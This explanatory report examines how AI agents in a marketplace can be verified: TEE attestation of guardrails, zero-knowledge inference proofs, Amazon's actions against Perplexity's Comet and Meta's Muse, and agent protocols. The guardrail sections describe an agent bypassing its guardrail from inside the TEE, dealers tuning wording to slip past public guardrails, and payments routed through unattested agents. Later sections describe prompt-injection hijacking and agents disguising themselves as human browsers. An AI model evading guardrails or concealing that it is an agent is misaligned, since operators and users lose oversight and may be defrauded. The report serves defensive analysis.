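The operator of the kitchen-equipment marketplace can't see whether a policy engine checks payments made by the rival dealer's agent. An inspection would expose the dealer's prompts and pricing, and its findings would soon be out of date. The operator needs evidence that comes with each message, that it can check for itself, and that reveals nothing else about the agent.

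*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a particular guardrail ran when an agent produced a particular response. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. It may apply fixed rules, as a policy engine does, or ask a language model for a judgement.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

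On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change any program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's and AMD's versions encrypt their memory, so even the operating system can't read it. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

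Isolation alone doesn't show the marketplace's operator that the guardrail ran, because the dealer might have loaded the wrong program. Remote attestation lets the operator check which program was loaded. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes it for public agencies that score grant applications with AI, and describes the usual procedure. When a program starts, the TEE computes a hash of the program's code and configuration, called the measurement. It puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that the machine's user can't reach. The party requesting the report can also send a random number (a nonce) for the TEE to include, so that nobody can reply with an old report.

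### A public wrapper around a private agent

Other people can recognise a measurement only if they know which program it belongs to, but a dealer doesn't want to publish its agent. Jin and colleagues therefore split the software into a public wrapper, which contains the guardrail and its settings, and the dealer's private agent, which includes its prompt. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper, which then takes in the agent as a secret input and passes all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. Dealers who use the same wrapper get the same measurement, even if their agents are different.

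If the household's agent asks the API agent for a quote, the wrapper gives the request $x$ to the private agent, applies the guardrail, and releases a response $r$. It also computes a hash of the two texts together:

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

The TEE signs a report containing $d$ and the wrapper's measurement $m$, and the wrapper sends the report with the response. The household's agent, or the operator on its behalf, makes three checks:

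1. It checks the signature against certificates from the company behind the TEE, such as AWS or Intel. If this fails, anyone could have written the report.
2. It computes the measurement of the published wrapper and compares it with $m$. A mismatch means that different software ran, such as a copy of the guardrail with a payment limit of $5,000.
3. It hashes the request it sent and the response it received, and compares the result with $d$. A mismatch means that somebody altered the text or attached the report to a different exchange.

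The order matters because $d$ is trustworthy only if the public wrapper computed it. A different program could have put any hash in that field.

Jin and colleagues simulated an attack on each check. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change. These were the simplest possible attacks, so the result shows that the software works as designed but is little evidence that it would catch a skilled attacker.

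The wrapper can also hash the response without the request, as it did when the researchers ran the agent as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. That would be risky in the marketplace. If the API agent answers "Yes, the owner has approved this invoice" about a $600 invoice, the dealer could later attach the same answer and report to a $6,000 invoice. Including the request in the hash prevents this if the request identifies the invoice.

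The Telegram agent also wrote "tee_verified: true" in a message to a user. A language model can write that line whether or not a TEE exists. The evidence is the signed report, which the wrapper attaches without passing it through the model.

### Delay and cost

For the experiment, Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages, in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. The agent used GPT-5.1, which stayed outside the TEE and answered through an API. Inside the TEE, the wrapper ran a relay that was the agent's only connection to a model, so the guardrail could examine everything the agent and the model sent each other.

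The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a small model from Meta, classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out the factual claims in a response and checks them by searching the web. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Writing the response (chat messages) | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
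| Loki check | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |
| Writing the response (factual questions) | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |

Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds, so an operator could check every message in a busy marketplace. The times varied a lot between responses, so the percentages are approximate. The choice of guardrail affects the delay more than the TEE does, since Loki takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary server.

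The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small one that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. A larger machine is needed because the TEE's memory has to hold the whole guardrail and a small operating system. Running it continuously for a month costs about $140 instead of $8, excluding the cost of the model. A dealer in espresso machines can afford that, but it might deter a hobbyist.

### Which of the three agents could use it

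The API agent is the easiest case because it calls a closed model over the internet, as the agent in the experiment did. Its dealer could move the surrounding software into a rented TEE and keep the prompt secret. The model's developer would not have to do anything.

For the open-weights agent, the operator should require a TEE in a data centre that the rival dealer doesn't control, because the dealer would have physical access to a TEE in their own back office, and the TEE is supposed to restrain them. The model could stay on the dealer's computers, and the wrapper could call it from the data centre, as it called GPT-5.1. The guardrail would still check each message and tool call that went through the wrapper.

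The household can't use the system, because the consumer agent's developer runs the agent and all its software. That developer could install the wrapper once for all its customers, but a single marketplace has little power to make it do so. The technology isn't the obstacle, since Google's Private AI Compute already relies on hardware attestation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

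Attestation could also reassure dealers who use the operator's shared gateway. If the operator ran its policy engine in a TEE and included the rules in the measured program, each dealer could check that no exemption for a favoured seller was in force when the engine refused a sale.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Proof-of-guardrail establishes that the guardrail ran, and it can also establish that the TEE loaded the charter text. It cannot establish that the guardrail judged correctly or that the agent took no action elsewhere. Because keeping the charter depends on all four, a valid report alone does not show an operator that the agent kept it.

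The measurement can show that the TEE loaded this charter text, but only if the text is part of the wrapper. If the dealer puts it in the agent's private prompt instead, the report doesn't show it. A charter inside the wrapper is much better evidence than a hash attached to a message, but the dealer could still use the private prompt to instruct the model to ignore the charter, so any rule that matters needs a guardrail to check it.

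The proof that a guardrail ran assumes that the wrapper has no flaw that lets the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might do this. The measurement would not change, because the TEE computed it before the agent ran any commands. They propose letting the developer add only prompts and other text to the wrapper, not its own code. This makes the system safer but less useful to a dealer with custom software.

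Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", and the guardrails in the experiment made many bad decisions. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims, but 29% of the claims it flagged were true.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest dealer can practise on a copy until it finds wording that gets a forbidden message through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while attaching a valid proof that the guardrail ran. They say that nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

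This is less of a problem for the $500 payment rule, which can be checked without a model's judgement, though the check still needs a reliable record of the owner's approval. For guardrails that do use a model, the operator could at least ask for proof of their error rate. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running safety tests inside a TEE so that users can verify that the model they are using passed. The same method might certify how often a guardrail is right, but not whether it was right about a particular message.

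Attestation can't prove that the agent took no action elsewhere. Each report covers one response from one program, so attestation misses payments made another way, as a policy engine does. The dealer could run an attested agent for messages and pay invoices through a second agent on a laptop, and every report from the first agent would still be valid.

A partial solution is to give only the attested program the means to act. Google's system gives a server credentials only after checking its attestation, and according to noze, a design that Anthropic published in 2025 releases keys in a similar way. A payment service could issue its key only to a wrapper with the right measurement. The agent on the laptop could not then pay from the dealer's account with that service, but the dealer could open another account with a bank that doesn't ask for attestation.

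### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation replaces trust in the dealer with trust in the company that provides the TEE. In the experiment that company was AWS, whose software measured the wrapper and protected the signing key. None of the checks described above would detect false reports signed by AWS. This is reasonable for most marketplaces, since AWS would lose much more from forging a signature than it could gain from a dealer's $700 payment.

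The hardware's known weaknesses are a more practical concern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker fits a device between a machine's memory modules and their slots to extract secrets from the TEE. Such attacks are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre, which is the main reason not to accept a TEE in a dealer's back office. NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models, also does not design its H100 chip to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

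*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone, without physical access to the machine, could extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret might be able to sign reports for programs that never ran. An operator therefore has to keep a list of the processors it accepts and update it when researchers find new flaws.

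Somebody also has to approve the reference measurement, the value that verifiers compare with the one in the report. In principle anyone can compute it from the wrapper's public code, but few households would, and a matching value doesn't show that the code is free of mistakes. Jin and colleagues expect casual users to rely on a community's judgement of which guardrails are good enough. In the marketplace, the operator would probably publish a list of accepted measurements.

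The operator has to keep updating the list of accepted measurements, because every repair to the wrapper changes its measurement. If the operator is slow to add the new value, it locks out dealers who updated promptly. If it is slow to remove the old one, dealers can keep using a version with a known flaw and still pass every check.

### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptography can prove what a model did without requiring trust in a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it, here the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, then writes the model's calculations as equations and proves that they hold.

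Many of these equations are long sums, because a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications. A common method for checking them is the sumcheck protocol. The prover claims that a sum over all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ bits has the value $v$:

$$\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} g(b) = v$$

The prover sends a short polynomial $g_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 should equal the parts of the sum where the first bit is 0 and 1. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = v$ and picks a random number. The prover must then justify the value of $g_1$ at that number in the same way, using the second bit. After $n$ rounds, only one value of $g$ remains to be checked, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 short rounds. A prover who starts with a false total has to keep lying, and the verifier is overwhelmingly likely to catch a lie because it picks the numbers at random.

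A proof takes little computation to check but an enormous amount to produce. The chips that run language models are fast at low-precision arithmetic, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers, and has to account for every intermediate value. In April 2026, Bicakci considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Such proofs have since become faster to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves a model with committed weights produced a given reply, and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*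 (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its main benchmark speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the present cost:

| Item | FlashProve with Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
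| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof (1,024 tokens) | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed of 110 tokens per second also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A request proved alone runs at about 17 tokens per second, so a full-length one takes about a minute. This is too slow to check every payment beforehand, but an operator could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen replies afterwards.

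In the training route, a dealer can retrain downloaded weights after the operator has tested them. FlashProve would let the operator detect this. If the operator recorded the tested model's commitment, later proofs would show whether the same weights produced the dealer's replies. Anthropic mentions a similar use, in which outside evaluators confirm that the public is getting the model they examined.

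The prototype isn't ready for this. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a charter and a short negotiation could easily exceed. It also covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model with this provable version, and none matched at every token. An honest dealer running the model in the usual way would therefore fail the strict check and have to switch to the provable version. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it for Claude.

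A company called Attestable advertises 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a 31-billion-parameter model, with a context of up to 16,000 tokens. But noze points out that the company calls these results early and has published nothing that would let outsiders repeat them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs as a product.

These proofs and TEEs also establish different things. FlashProve proves which weights produced a reply, but not that a guardrail checked the reply before the agent acted. A proof could help when the guardrail is itself a language model. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service, and the TEE could not confirm which model answered. A zero-knowledge proof could, but FlashProve can't produce one for Llama Guard 3, because it works only with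 models that, like Maverick, use just part of their network for each token, and Llama Guard 3 uses all of it.

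## Amazon's conditions of use and the agents of Perplexity and Meta

Attestation and cryptographic proofs work only if whoever runs the agent installs the necessary software. An access condition does not require this, and Amazon has tried to impose one on two shopping agents built by other companies. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user, and in September 2026 it blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store.

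### What the terms require, and who has agreed to them

Customers accept Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) by using its website. The version of 30 May 2025 has a section on agents, which it defines as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody. An agent must:

- identify itself at all times, by putting "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string, a label that software sends with each request for a web page;
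- not hide that it is an agent, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or by solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software;
- answer truthfully if asked whether it is a human or a computer;
- not get round any measure that blocks or limits agents;
- stay away if Amazon asks it to.

Amazon may also limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion". *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, from the monitoring service ConductAtlas, records the same wording in August 2026 and lists the clause as unique among the 352 platforms the service tracks.

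These rules amount to a small charter. They require an agent to identify itself, mainly to the platform. The disclosure rule in the kitchen-equipment marketplace is similar, but it requires agents to identify themselves to the people they deal with.

The customer is the party who has clearly agreed to these terms. By using Amazon, customers accept them for themselves and their households, and take responsibility for whatever happens under their accounts. The section on agents applies to anyone who might "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". That could describe a developer as well as a shopper, but being described in a contract doesn't make a company a party to it. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's complaints about Muse all concern Meta's conduct, while the document Amazon is enforcing binds the shopper.

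If Amazon closed an account over an undisclosed agent, the customer would lose a store they depend on, with very little loss to the developer. A developer may still become bound by the terms if it opens its own accounts. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, Perplexity opened such accounts in 2024 for an earlier service that placed customers' orders through a few accounts Perplexity managed.

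### From a warning letter to an injunction

According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed in 2024 to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant working inside customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

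Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA requires a company to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon customers had given Comet permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney gave more weight to Amazon's refusal, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal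 appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter.

Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. It required Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. She gave Perplexity a week to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the injunction never took effect.

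If Chesney's reasoning had survived, it would have given platform operators a powerful way to enforce a charter. An operator could have written to the developer of any agent that broke the rules to withdraw permission, then treated every later visit by that agent to a customer's account as hacking.

### Who "accesses" a website

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on how Comet's assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

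Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains the judges' reasoning. They held that accessing a computer means entering the system itself. The law punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. Because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", the judges concluded that the user had entered Amazon's system with the tool's help. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

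Amazon had argued that the route through the user's computer should make no difference. In its view, the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). This argument has some merit, since Perplexity's servers choose each step. But the judges were also worried that Amazon's theory might make ordinary shoppers liable under the CFAA, a criminal law, for using an agent. They cited the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused, as a further reason for their reading.

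The Californian claim was likely to fail for the same reason. The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns and thought its evidence of harm, such as the chance that the assistant would miss the best price, was weak.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. They left open claims based on contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), and cases where a developer controls its agent so closely that the developer itself enters the website. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

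Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, and according to Search Engine Journal no judge asked for a vote on the request.

In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relied more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity asked for dismissal. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims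 Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Amazon may not win the two claims that can proceed, but they show how a developer could lose the protection of the August ruling. An employee who logs in to Amazon to test an agent is a person, not a tool. If an assistant on some devices contacted Amazon from Perplexity's servers instead of the user's device, the judges' main reason for ruling against Amazon would no longer apply.

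### The block on Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each user gets a virtual machine, a computer that runs as software in a data centre, and the agent operates an ordinary browser on it. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to the notice, Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

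Bishop (2026) was the first to report the block, in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon gave three reasons: Meta had never told Amazon that Muse would visit the store, Muse doesn't identify itself, and Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials".

Meta had said on launch day that a service in the user's virtual machine stores Muse's passwords and that the model is given only placeholders. Another component swaps in the real password as a request leaves the machine. If this is accurate, a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing a password, because the model never has it. But Muse does store passwords, on a machine that Meta provides, so Amazon's description isn't plainly wrong. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design and no published evidence for Amazon's concern. Attestation of the software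 in the virtual machine might settle the matter, but Meta would have to offer it.

The August ruling that protected Perplexity may not protect Meta, because Muse runs in the cloud and not on the shopper's own device. Amazon didn't have to test whether the ruling applied before it blocked Muse, which it did twelve days after the launch without a court order or Meta's agreement.

### Four means of keeping an agent out

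Amazon used or tried four different means against these agents, and they reach different people.

| Means | What the operator does | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Sets rules for agents and closes the accounts of customers who break them | Customers who accepted the terms | The agent's developer may not be a party |
| robots.txt | Publishes a file asking named software to stay away | Developers who choose to respect it | It enforces nothing |
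| Technical blocking | Refuses to serve pages to the agent | Any agent the operator can recognise | The developer can disguise the agent |
| Anti-hacking law | Asks a court to stop whoever accesses the site without permission | The person or company that "accesses" the site | This may be the shopper and not the developer |

A robots.txt file lists user agent strings and the pages that software with each string may fetch, but these rules are only requests. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon added six AI-related crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to its file in August 2025. When Search Engine Journal read the file on 22 September 2026, Amazon was using it to ask 99 named agents to stay off the whole site, including Perplexity's crawler and three of Meta's. Amazon couldn't list Muse because Meta has published no name for it. If Comet's assistant sent the same string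 as Chrome, Amazon couldn't list that string without also turning away everyone who shops with Chrome.

Terms of service and blocking work best together. The terms don't stop any software, but they give the operator a published reason for a block and let it act against the customer too. If the developer kept defeating the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did, the operator could have turned to anti-hacking law. Since August 2026, operators in the western states can't count on that law against agents that work through the user's computer.

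Other civil claims may take its place. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman interprets the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. The supplier of a tool may therefore be liable even when its customers use it.

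### When an agent looks like a customer

Suppose the kitchen-equipment marketplace adopts Amazon's way of disclosing agents, and the household's consumer agent visits to look for an oven. Its browser requests a page and sends a user agent string and a cookie, a small piece of data that shows which account is logged in. The string includes "Agent/" and the agent's name if the agent complies, and otherwise matches the one Chrome sends. The visitor's software writes the string and the marketplace's server can't check it, so the server can't tell a noncompliant agent from the householder from that one request.

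The operator has to look for other signs, such as an agent opening ten product pages in four seconds or filling in an address form without a typing error. But the developer can slow the agent down and add a few mistakes, which is why Amazon's terms forbid imitating human typing and browsing. That ban has the same difficulty as the duty to disclose, because the operator has to detect the agent before objecting to the imitation.

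Amazon can also look at the network address a request comes from. Muse's requests probably come from a data centre, while most shoppers connect from homes, offices and phones. Amazon could have recognised Muse this way, though it hasn't explained how it did so. Comet is harder to identify by address because its requests come from the shopper's own computer and internet connection. Amazon still detected Comet in August 2025, but had to find a new way to detect it after Perplexity changed the software.

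Developers that expect platforms to refuse their agents have an incentive to move them from the cloud to users' devices, which works against the charter. Operators find it harder to recognise an agent that runs on the user's own device, and after the Ninth Circuit's decision its developer is also safer from anti-hacking claims.

Stricter detection also mistakes more real customers for agents. A shopper who connects through an employer's network, or who has a disability and uses software to fill in forms, may look much like an agent. Each false alarm costs the marketplace a sale, so its operator will probably let visitors through when it is unsure about them.

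Asking visitors whether they are AI agents could help a little. Amazon's terms require agents to answer such questions truthfully, and a model trained to be honest about being an AI might do so even if the software around it imitates Chrome. But a model trained to resist prompt injection might ignore a question on a web page. The software could also answer the question before it reached the model.

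The terms discourage agents from identifying themselves. Amazon can refuse any agent it likes, so an agent that identifies itself gains no right to enter and becomes easy to block. In PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas predicts that most website operators "will just outright block" agents that browse their sites. A developer who agrees with him has little reason to disclose that its agent is an agent. The marketplace could change this by promising to admit any agent that identifies itself and follows the other rules, and to exclude it only for a stated breach.

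A name alone doesn't prove who developed an agent. A careless developer could label its agent "Agent/Muse" and leave Meta to take the blame for its behaviour. Signed agent identities would prevent this impersonation, but they wouldn't prevent the simpler trick of sending no identity and posing as a person.

### Security, choice and advertising

Amazon defends its rules largely on security grounds. An agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and can spend money. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection and that Comet would ask users for banking details on a fraudulent site. If Amazon knows which sessions belong to an agent, it can watch them more closely and cut them off when somebody finds a flaw. Amazon also says that agents may choose a worse price or slower delivery, and that customers will blame Amazon.

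Amazon also argues that an agent should have the consent of the business it buys from, as well as the customer's. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, and said that applications which buy from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. A restaurant, for example, can decline to appear in a delivery app.

Perplexity replies that the choice of assistant belongs to the user. It accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Perplexity sees sending software to a shop as no different from sending a friend or an employee. Meta hasn't publicly responded to Amazon's block, but it designed Muse on a similar idea. It tells users in its product description that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

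The right to choose an assistant is a good argument against banning agents, but a weaker one against requiring them to identify themselves. A person who sends an employee to a shop doesn't usually need the employee to pretend to be them. But Amazon's terms let it turn away any agent that identifies itself, so a developer that accepts the duty to disclose must also accept that Amazon may exclude its agent.

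Critics suspect that Amazon mainly wants to protect its advertising, which earned $68.6 billion in 2025. Sellers pay for prominent places in search results, and these are worth less if software does the searching. Perplexity's lawyers wrote that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" in a filing quoted by Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon answered that it was worried about its reputation when customers missed cheaper products and faster delivery, not about them missing advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. When it extended its robots.txt file in 2025, Kaziukėnas wrote that if agents are the future of shopping, "Amazon wants to build it itself".

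The commercial motive is plausible, but a rule can protect both customers and advertising. Amazon's treatment of agents that identify themselves would be better evidence of its motive. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Amazon was talking to the makers of other agents and expected to work with them over time. Amazon also points out that its own agent, Buy for Me, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. The charge of self-interest would be much weaker if Amazon admitted agents that disclose their identity on terms similar to those for its own agent. If it refused them all, the disclosure rule would look more like a way of finding competitors.

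The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of computer crime law would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Reporters and researchers also use automated tools on websites whose owners might prefer them not to.

This worry remains if the dispute moves to contract law. Goldman warns that if every website sets its own conditions, people could accidentally incur serious legal liability unless they check the terms of each site they visit. He accepts that operators need the power to exclude hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

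### What exclusion would do for the marketplace

The operator of the kitchen-equipment marketplace could turn away the consumer agent as Amazon turned away Muse. It could also suspend the two dealers, who accepted its terms to sell there. Suspension would hurt a dealer, but the consumer agent's developer might not notice losing access to one small website. Turning the agent away would also hurt a small marketplace more than it hurts Amazon, because the household may send its agent to another shop.

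None of the three can delete the charter, because the operator keeps it and applies it from outside. They can still avoid it by disguising an agent or by acting where the operator can't see them. The operator can enforce the ban on dividing markets better than a policy engine could, because it can study its sales records for as long as it needs before suspending anyone. However, ordinary specialisation would look the same as market division in those records.

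The payment rule is harder to enforce because, as with a shared gateway, the operator can't easily verify human approval and doesn't see payments made elsewhere. It may therefore miss breaches for which it would otherwise exclude an agent.

Anyone can read Amazon's terms, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Amazon applies them equally to its own agents, its partners' agents and its competitors'. Amazon can also amend the terms at any time, and they give an excluded agent's developer no right of appeal. If a marketplace copied these terms, its operator would both write the charter and decide when somebody had broken it. The dealers could ask for safeguards like Ghoroghi's, such as notice of changes and human adjudicators, but the operator would be free to refuse.

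## What agent protocols can require of those who join

Amazon's terms cover one store, and any other operator that wants similar rules has to write and enforce its own. A protocol, which is a set of message formats and procedures that programs share, could apply a rule much more widely. Email protocols, for example, let different companies' email programs exchange mail. Agents that use a protocol can't read messages in another format, so its maintainers can add a requirement that reaches every developer who wants to connect. The requirement is still a condition of access, but it applies at every connection rather than in one store.

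### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and that it joined MCP and AGENTS.md in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

In the kitchen-equipment marketplace, the household's agent could use A2A to ask the API agent for a quote, and the API agent could use MCP to look up the price of an oven. Every A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed place on its website that describes its skills and how to reach it. The household's agent reads the card, sends its request and usually gets back a numbered task, which moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

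A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The household's agent sees the card, the task and the result, but not the dealer's model, prompt or tools. Rivals can therefore trade without exposing their software, but the protocol's rules can directly govern only the messages their agents exchange.

Within that limit, software can enforce a rule very well. Since version 1.0, an agent that starts a task and then sends an ordinary message in the same stream triggers an error, so nobody has to notice the breach or decide on a penalty. Software could enforce a charter just as strictly if the charter's rules concerned the order of messages, but the marketplace's rules mostly concern money and competition.

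### Six features of a governed group

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether existing protocols could support a group of agents that makes decisions together under rules. They read the specifications of five protocols and looked for six features, which they drew from political theory, research on multi-agent systems and regulation:

- **Membership:** procedures for admitting agents, giving them roles and removing them.
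- **Deliberation:** a structured way to make claims, challenge them and respond.
- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds.
- **Preserved dissent:** a place for minority views in the record of a decision.
- **Human escalation:** conditions under which a decision goes to a person.
- **Audit:** a log that reveals tampering and lets others reconstruct the decision.

In their example, five agents decide whether a computer system's design meets compliance rules. A security agent challenges a claim for lacking evidence of encryption. Votes stay sealed until every agent has voted, and the security agent's dissent goes into the record. If average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a vice-president.

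Existing protocols could carry all these messages, just as an email can carry a ballot. But software that implements only the protocol would not recognise a message as a vote, so it could not reject a second vote from the same agent. Kang and Diponegoro gave credit only for features that a specification itself defines.

| Protocol | Purpose | Membership | Deliberation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
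| MCP | Access to tools and data | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Delegating tasks to other agents | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| ACP (from IBM) | Structured messages and negotiation | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| ANP | Routing messages across a network | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Records of identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Partial | Absent | Partial |

The table leaves out voting, preserved dissent and human escalation because Kang and Diponegoro found none of them in any of the five protocols. Even a "partial" rating can reflect little support. A2A gets one for membership because directories can list agent cards, but an agent only has to publish a card to join, and the protocol has no procedure for expelling it.

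Kang and Diponegoro mark human escalation strictly. MCP lets a server request human input during a tool call, but they do not count this because the protocol doesn't specify when a person must decide. The feature would still help with the marketplace's payment rule, since a payment server could request approval of a $700 invoice. But as with the shared gateway, the dealer's own software could answer in the owner's place.

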